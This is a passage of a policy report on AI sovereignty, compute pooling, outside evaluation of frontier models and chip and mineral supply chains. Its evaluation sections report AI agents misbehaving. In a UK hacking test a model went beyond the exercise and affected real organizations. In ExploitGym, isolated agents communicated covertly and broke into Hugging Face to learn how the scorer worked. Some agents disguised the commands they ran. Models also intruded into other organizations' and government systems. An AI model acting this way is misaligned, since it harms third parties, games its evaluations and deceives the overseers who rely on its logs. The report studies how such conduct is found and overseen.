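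Britain has followed much of this advice. It has committed £2 billion to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and it has one of the best government teams for testing models. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain still lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure for a country this well equipped is mainly diplomatic.

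### Pooling computing power

Several countries can pool their money to buy a machine that none of them could afford alone. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, is the most detailed recent proposal for pooling. It calls for democracies to combine their land, electricity, capital and supply chains so that most of the world's AI infrastructure ends up in democratic countries.

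Their argument rests on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States, such a center would be worth roughly $10 billion to its owner over its life. Each year of delay would reduce that value by about $550 million, a larger loss than if electricity prices doubled. By their estimates, a large data center takes about 24 months from the start of construction to first operation in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They therefore advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend money on subsidies. The figures depend on guesses about future chip prices, but the emphasis on speed is plausible because chips make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere.

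In the Carnegie proposal, Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a "loose network" led by the United States, without a formal structure. Members would speed up one another's investments, share safety research and agree on common rules for reporting incidents, but they would not jointly own computing power, so this is not a pool in the ordinary sense. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge allies' doubts about American reliability and answer that American technology remains indispensable. The June order against Anthropic, which came four days after they published the paper, made no exception for allies, and a coalition without binding rules would not have prevented that.

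Middle powers could instead pool resources without the United States. France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a data center venture worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for coalitions of middle powers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues object that such groups would be too small to compete with China or would tie democracies to governments that don't share their principles. Their small size matters less if the aim is a dependable fallback rather than a frontier model.

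The European Union has gone furthest toward actually sharing capacity. It has a network of 19 AI computing centers, and on July 30, 2026 it invited bids to build seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors. Each site would be about four times as powerful as a current center, so the seven would more than double the network's computing power. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) lists Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as backers of the largest sites.

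The money is less certain than the announcement suggests. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. The Commission wants the sites working by mid-2028 (Andrei Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*). Phillips-Robins and colleagues had criticized the program as slow before the call opened. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, the same month the Commission received 76 expressions of interest. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, as many as one gigafactory is supposed to have in 2028.

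Countries that share a machine must also settle who decides how to use it. Suppose a small country pays 2% of the cost of a gigafactory and receives 2% of its computing time. It could use 2,000 chips all year, which is useful for running public services, or the whole machine for about a week, which is useful for training a model. Members who want different things would have to agree on a schedule. In a crisis, the host country's police and power company would have physical access to the building, while the other members would have only a contract. Private investors who put up two-thirds of the money will also expect a say, and they may prefer paying customers to ministries.

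Some members also want rules about who may take part. CSET reports that President Emmanuel Macron has asked for sovereignty criteria in choosing gigafactories and for a European preference in public purchasing. Such a preference would help European cloud companies, including French ones, but it would not change where the chips come from.

### Sovereignty as a product

The main criticism of sovereign AI is that the companies and government selling it are the ones countries want to depend on less. In April 2026, the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program. Consortia of American companies assemble packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers and compete for federal support. The Trump administration says that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology", which in practice means American technology.

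Buyers of such a package could decide how to set up the systems and which rules apply to their use. But according to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), the chips, the best models and much of the underlying cloud would remain under American control even if a local company ran the building. Many countries want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington will change the rules, and the program does little to address that fear.

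The suppliers' one good argument is that a system confined to one country can be less reliable than one spread over several. In 2021, a fire at a Strasbourg data center owned by the French company OVH destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no backup elsewhere. In March 2026, Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centers in the Emirates, where rules that keep data in the country had limited backups abroad. CNAS concludes that sovereignty should mean continuity in a crisis instead of control over a location. A country that fears an order from the American government more than a fire or a missile could keep its backup in a third country.

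Companies used the word "sovereign" before Washington did. Nvidia has promoted "sovereign AI" to governments for years, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe. Yew and colleagues argue that such offers let the seller decide what sovereignty means. For example, Nvidia's software for building national models is free to download, but commercial use requires a license starting at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a country with 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year. Its engineers would also learn methods that tie them to Nvidia.

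Yew and colleagues compare this with the oil industry in the Middle East. In the first half of the twentieth century, British and American companies obtained concessions that gave them exclusive rights to a territory's oil. Aramco, then an American company, hired historians to present its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's share with complicated formulas that limited what the two sides could negotiate. When governments later took over the industry, many still depended on foreign experts, because local workers had learned to operate the companies' machines but engineering and research had stayed abroad.

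The comparison is useful because it shows why skills matter. Ownership gave oil states less control than they expected until they could also understand and change what they owned. Yew and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much technology a supplier passes on. One question would be whether a national team could modify its model without the supplier's tools. A.X K1 would probably do fairly well on such a test, and a cloud operated by Oracle would do worse.

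AI differs from oil in other ways, as Yew and colleagues partly acknowledge. Oil companies bought something already in the ground, and the wells stayed when the companies left. A government that seized a data center would own chips that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect operators to replace every four years. Späth adds that a country can usually buy oil from someone else, whereas several layers of AI have only one or two suppliers. Model weights are an exception that favors the buyer, because a country can use a downloaded model without depleting it.

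### What partial control is worth

Defenders of sovereign AI reply that a country can bargain better with some control than with none. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government that hosts a data center can tax it, inspect it and require the operator to work with local firms. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a site is easier to regulate than one that serves the country from another continent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues even suggest that a group of hosts could gain power like that of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, since taking a few percent of the world's computing power offline would be disruptive.

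The OPEC comparison is probably too strong. OPEC members control their oil, but many host countries would be threatening to cut power to machines that belong to Microsoft or Amazon. Doing so would also harm their own users and make it hard to attract another investor, so by Hirschman's reasoning the threat would be weak.

A fallback gives a country a more dependable advantage because it reduces what the country would lose in a cutoff. If Ontario's hospitals could switch to a locally run model within a day, they would lose some quality and convenience, and a foreign government would gain much less by threatening to cut them off. This is true even if the local model is clearly worse and runs on American chips, as long as the chips are already in place.

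Some dependent countries can also bargain with inputs further up the supply chain. South Korea has memory chip makers, and the Netherlands has ASML. A country such as Kenya has no comparable industry, but it has geothermal power, and data center developers are short of electricity. Its bargaining position is probably strongest before construction begins. If a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site about $550 million, a government that can approve the project and connect it to the grid quickly could ask in return for reserved computing time, training for local engineers and the right to inspect.

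## Can public bodies check what the companies tell them?

A right to inspect is of little use if inspectors see only what the developer chooses to show them. Every public rule on AI depends on knowledge that the companies hold. The Commerce Department had to judge how dangerous Fable 5 was before it could sensibly impose or lift controls. Before the European Commission can fine a company for failing to reduce a risk, it has to show that the risk existed. Cloud records show how large a training run was but little about the resulting model. A dependent country mostly relies on the judgment of testers in Britain or the United States.

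If outsiders can't check what the companies tell them, then people who think the companies already govern AI are largely right, whatever powers the law gives to others. But if they can, public bodies can use money and legal authority to reduce the companies' advantage in knowledge.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the model itself, preferably before release, while the developer can still change it easily. Evaluators also ask for a version without safeguards, because filters can hide information, such as details about pathogens, that anyone who gets past them could use. These tests measure what a model can do, but to learn how it behaves in everyday work, an evaluator needs transcripts from inside the company, ideally with the model's written reasoning.

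Some research also requires a model's weights. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 leading chips would be enough for a government evaluation cluster. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 512 chips would cost about $9 million a year. Protecting the weights is harder than getting the chips, because a government that holds a frontier model's weights becomes a target for other states' hackers. The memo cites a warning from the consulting firm Gladstone AI that no existing data center or AI laboratory could keep those hackers out.

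| What the evaluator needs | What it helps to show | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | Its abilities, while the developer can still change it | The developer |
| A version without safeguards | What someone could do after getting past the filters | The developer |
| Transcripts and internal reports | How the model behaves in real work, and what the company already suspects | The developer; a court, in a lawsuit |
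| Weights | How the model works inside | The developer, if the evaluator can protect them |
| Computing power | Whether a result holds up over many runs | Whoever funds the evaluator; often the developer, as free credit |
| A secure facility | How the model handles secret material, such as weapons data | The government |
| Expert staff | What the results mean | Whoever sets the evaluator's budget and pay |
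| Freedom to publish | Whether anyone else learns the result | The developer, by contract; for public testers, also their government |

With enough money, public bodies can get the computing power, buildings and staff they need to check what companies tell them. Getting whatever else they need depends mostly on the developer's consent, except in the EU, where officials can now demand much of it.

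### The American testing center

The US government's main AI testers work at a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It took its latest name around the time of a September 2026 executive order, described in Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

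By May 2026 the center had voluntary agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 deals, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The center had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified facilities. So the companies have agreed to several of the hardest items in the table.

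NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes developers' participation as voluntary, so the center can't make them wait for its results. Access is uneven even within the government. Weeks after the release of Mythos, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still couldn't use it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

IFP put the center's budget for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million: a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimated the center would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP talked to evaluation organizations, estimated how many people each task would take, and assumed each person would cost about $350,000 including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people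 but no computing power.

IFP wants a bigger center, and its estimate uses one senior salary for all staff, which is too high for administrators and too low for top researchers. The FAS memo still gives a similar range, $67 million to $155 million a year. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the center.

The center has other problems. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year as of November. The loan ran only through fiscal 2026, which may explain the figure. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. At the end of September, none of the center's six teams was hiring.

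The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. On November 24 the center invited comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the draft covers how to run evaluations and doesn't report what the center found in any company's model. The public therefore can't tell whether the center's testers have found something alarming since the summer or, if they have, what the developer did about it.

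In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to two White House officials. Some people hope this will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House will soften or withhold its findings. Testers close to the president could get a dangerous model stopped more quickly, but the president's staff could also suppress an embarrassing result more easily.

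### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access, but it has far more money than the American center. It started with £100 million. According to the Associated Press, the American center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the institute's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending.

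On August 4, 2026, the institute also published a finding that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. It had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer leaves the connection on by default. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a further report from the institute.

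This is good evidence that a public tester can depend on a company for access and still publish bad news about that company's model. But British access also depends on the US government, because the wording of the June order against Anthropic made no exception for testers from allied governments.

### What happens after a bad finding

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, is not a public body, but it publishes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Its reviews of Anthropic are therefore useful for seeing what effect a critical finding has.

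In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of a model automating AI research. METR published its original review together with an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The criticism was useful because it improved the report, but METR had no power over the models themselves.

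The next report, from August, covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited abilities are a poor basis for lasting reassurance because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

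Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Readers still can't judge the withheld examples for themselves.

Anthropic made much heavier use of its right to redact in METR's next project, which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have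 been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, particularly for people who worry about the speed of AI progress, but Anthropic also decides which information qualifies.

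The same project let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

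### Who set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

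Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, studied this at OpenAI's offices for six days. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI also chose the dates to examine, June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover earlier misbehavior during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could describe the scope and terms of the work.

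The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and read transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected with keywords. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

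To check how complete their set of agents was, the inspectors drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other inspectors who depend on a company for data could use the same method if they have a second record to sample from.

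Even complete logs can be misleading. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Most transcripts were also far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI for this work, equivalent to 4% of the American testing center's annual appropriation.

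The investigators also worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR has itself called for wider inquiries. The Decoder reports that these would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause, which could take weeks or months.

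### What nobody has reported yet

An evaluator can't ask for the records of an incident it doesn't know about. In the twelve weeks before OpenAI told Australia that a model had entered its Medicare statistics portal, Australian officials had no reason to ask the company about it. They might have spotted it in the portal's own records, but those could not show why the model had gone there or whether it had tried other government systems. Officials would still have needed OpenAI's transcripts to find that out.

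A strict reporting deadline solves only part of this problem, because a company may not know about an incident either. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had got into other organizations' systems. The search missed some transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). A duty to report incidents within five days of learning about them would not have produced a report of this one for seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Requiring regular searches like these would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

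### Access that a company can take back

The Anthropic search is one of the better arguments for voluntary access, since the company found the fourth incident only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. Access has also widened quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Compulsory powers might not have achieved this so soon, because a company under formal investigation has good reason to let its lawyers decide what investigators see.

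Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September and compared it to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees.

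The objection about authority is the most serious. Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and METR could do little more than tell the public. More staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not change that. The suspicion that friendly evaluators will say what a company wants to hear has less support so far, because METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence. But METR has agreed each time that the overall risk was low, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond if METR disagreed.

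Companies can also shape what public bodies hear simply by how they describe an incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were due to misconfigured tests rather than "misaligned goals", and later backed away from that explanation. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. A legislature without access to the transcripts would have had trouble challenging the original explanation.

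Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, has a different objection to relying on trusted auditors. Accountants check a company's books against established standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the evidence should be public, so that many researchers can examine it and standards can develop. The objection would apply to a government inspector with full legal powers as much as to METR. Publishing the evidence would conflict with redactions meant to keep research secrets from competitors.

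With legal powers, public bodies could at least stop a company from choosing the dates and the questions. The FAS memo recommends that the White House study whether the government needs subpoena powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and tell Congress where new laws may be necessary. Public bodies would still need staff who know what to ask for, and the American center now has very little money to hire them.

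An adverse finding that delayed a release against the developer's wishes would be the clearest proof that outside checks have force. This would happen if, for example, the British institute found that a new model could take over a power company's network, the developer disagreed, and the model stayed off the market until the developer fixed the problem. No case so far quite fits. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but it cooperated, and no published test result explains the request. The June order did go against Anthropic's wishes, but it began with a warning from Amazon, not a finding by a public tester. Critics of voluntary access would be proved right if a company expelled its evaluators after a damaging report and suffered no consequences.

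California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may provide a smaller test sooner by bringing out OpenAI's internal documents. If these match METR's account, six days of voluntary access will have worked fairly well. If the important failures were in the training and safeguards that METR had agreed not to examine, OpenAI's control over what METR could ask will have mattered more than how openly it answered.

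## How long will control of the inputs last?

Outside checks on a few American developers matter most while those developers make the most capable models. Similarly, a cloud company's records can reveal a large training run only while developers need to rent a large data center. The June order kept foreigners from using Mythos 5, but it did not cover any other developer's model with the same abilities. If control of the inputs is fading, both the power it gives and the oversight that people hope to build on it are temporary. If a legislature takes five years to set up a compute regulator, the regulator might no longer be useful by the time it starts work.

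A company could keep its overall lead for longer than it is the only one with a particular ability. Competitors could match each of its models within a year, and the company could still stay ahead for a long time by making better ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 also measured how far the model got in each attempt to take over the simulated network, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models ran their own code on the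 target in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company. But the American models had their safeguards switched off for the test, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal choosing between K3 and an American model with its safeguards on, the practical gap was probably smaller than the gap in these scores.

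K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, then caught up with the best closed models of June. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, about five months after the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos 5. Anyone with enough chips could then download and run a model roughly as good at hacking.

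Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in general ability range from about four to eight months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its general index, slightly more than when it last measured in October 2025. The American testing center estimated about eight months for DeepSeek V4, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By December the institute thought the gap had broadly held. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking as of October.

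These estimates cover different models and tasks, and Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number hides which abilities have caught up. K3, for example, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in one set of tests on building website and app interfaces, which helps explain the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the government testers found it far behind at hacking. Even K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a widely used general index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

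All these comparisons also leave out models that outsiders can't test. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff is further ahead than public tests can show, and it can use that model to help build the next one. If developers hold back more of their best models, the measured gap could shrink while the real gap grows.

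### Who uses open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33% for American models, according to Akimitsu. But OpenRouter's figures leave out many users of American models, such as people who use ChatGPT directly.

Counting activity also favors cheap models, because people can afford to use them more. AISI calculates that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. By revenue, however, the gap is large. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. But revenue understates the use of open-weight models, since a bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines may pay the developer nothing, and nobody has a good count of this private use.

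### Cheaper models and scarcer chips

The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. The estimate is now two years old. Prices also reflect competition and better chips, so the compute required probably fell by less.

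More efficient training helps smaller developers match the abilities of older models, but it helps the leaders too. If a new method halves the compute needed for training, a company with ten times as much compute as its rival still has ten times as much. Gomes adds that being able to run someone else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one. If the country uses the model through a foreign API, it still depends on the provider, however low the price.

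Cheaper models have not made chips less scarce, because people use AI so much more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and that the hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a country kept buying the same amount, its share of new computing power would fall by about 60% in one year and 84% in two.

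The capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, by 4.6 times in a year. Epoch AI's measure of this capacity includes chips' memory and the connections between chips as well as their speed, so it favors whoever can buy the newest hardware. But memory is in short supply, and nearly all advanced packaging depends on TSMC. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory, yet even Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply.

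The need for electricity could spread data centers to more countries. A typical new American power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection, Akimitsu reports, which gives companies a reason to build in countries with spare power. Those countries would have some jurisdiction over the data centers, but Microsoft or Google could still own the chips.

Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines. A Canadian company that rents chips from Amazon to run K3 no longer depends on Moonshot, but Amazon can still close its account. Open weights therefore weaken the developer's control much more than the cloud company's, at least for customers who need a lot of computing power.

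### Chinese chips, made and smuggled

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s this year, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Some of that output depends on foreign memory. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

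Epoch also considers an optimistic case for 2030 in which China starts 18 times as many wafers for this memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, only 12–18% of Epoch's estimate for Nvidia in 2028. These forecasts leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors and assume China won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. An earlier breakthrough would change the forecasts, and China might have reasons to keep it secret.

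China also obtains chips in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up a third of China's computing power at the median and most of it at the top of the range. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts have not yet ruled on most of them, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

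Trade records also suggest large diversions. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since customs records can differ for other reasons.

Smuggling matters a lot for Chinese developers but much less for the global balance of computing power. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be only about 8% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia alone should ship more in 2026 than the whole industry's total through 2025, so chips smuggled in earlier years will soon be a small part of the world's supply.

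### When mutual dependence restrains anyone

No country controls the whole chip supply chain. ASML's lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Akimitsu. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean, and China refines most of the world's supply of several essential minerals.

By Hirschman's reasoning, mutual dependence restrains two countries only if breaking off trade would hurt both about equally. The United States and China were in something like this position in late 2025, when both suspended new restrictions. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, however, argues that the United States can't match China's combination of a protected home market and huge production capacity without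 a coalition. If that is right, Washington needs the cooperation of countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, which gives them some influence over American policy.

A country may also lack full control over who can buy from its factories. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that Taiwan and the United States share control over who can buy from TSMC, because TSMC depends on American and allied equipment.

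For a country that controls no part of the chain, each additional supplier it depends on is another that can refuse to sell. If it depends on six countries that decide independently, and each has a 2% chance of cutting it off in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. In practice, allies often act together, which makes a cutoff somewhat less likely than 11% but harder to get around.

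The speed of a cutoff also matters. An order against an API can end service within hours, as happened in June. A ban on gallium or lithography machines doesn't stop chips that are already running, but it makes them harder to replace over time. Restricting minerals or machines is therefore a slow way to respond to the sudden loss of a model.

Cutting others off also gives them a reason to find another source. After China restricted gallium in 2023, companies announced projects to recover it in at least six countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea. Opponents of American chip controls argue that the controls likewise push China to develop its own chip industry. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* replies that Beijing identified chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and would build its own industry even while buying American chips. China's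 efforts did begin long before the 2022 controls, but the loss of Nvidia's chips probably sped them up by sending large Chinese customers to Huawei.

### Rebuilding the refineries

China's hold over minerals is also something that other countries could change. Akimitsu compares where minerals are in the ground with where companies mine and refine them. Concentration rises at each step for every mineral with figures for all three:

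| Mineral | Largest share of reserves | Largest share of mining | Largest share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | China, 32% | China, 78% | China, 93% |
| Rare earths | China, 52% | China, 69% | China, 90% |
| Cobalt | Congo, 50% | Congo, 73% | China, 79% |
| Copper | Chile, 18% | Chile, 23% | China, 48% |

China has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. Gallium occurs in small amounts in aluminum ore, so it doesn't need its own mines. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the refined ore from which aluminum is made, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminum and zinc production could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces.

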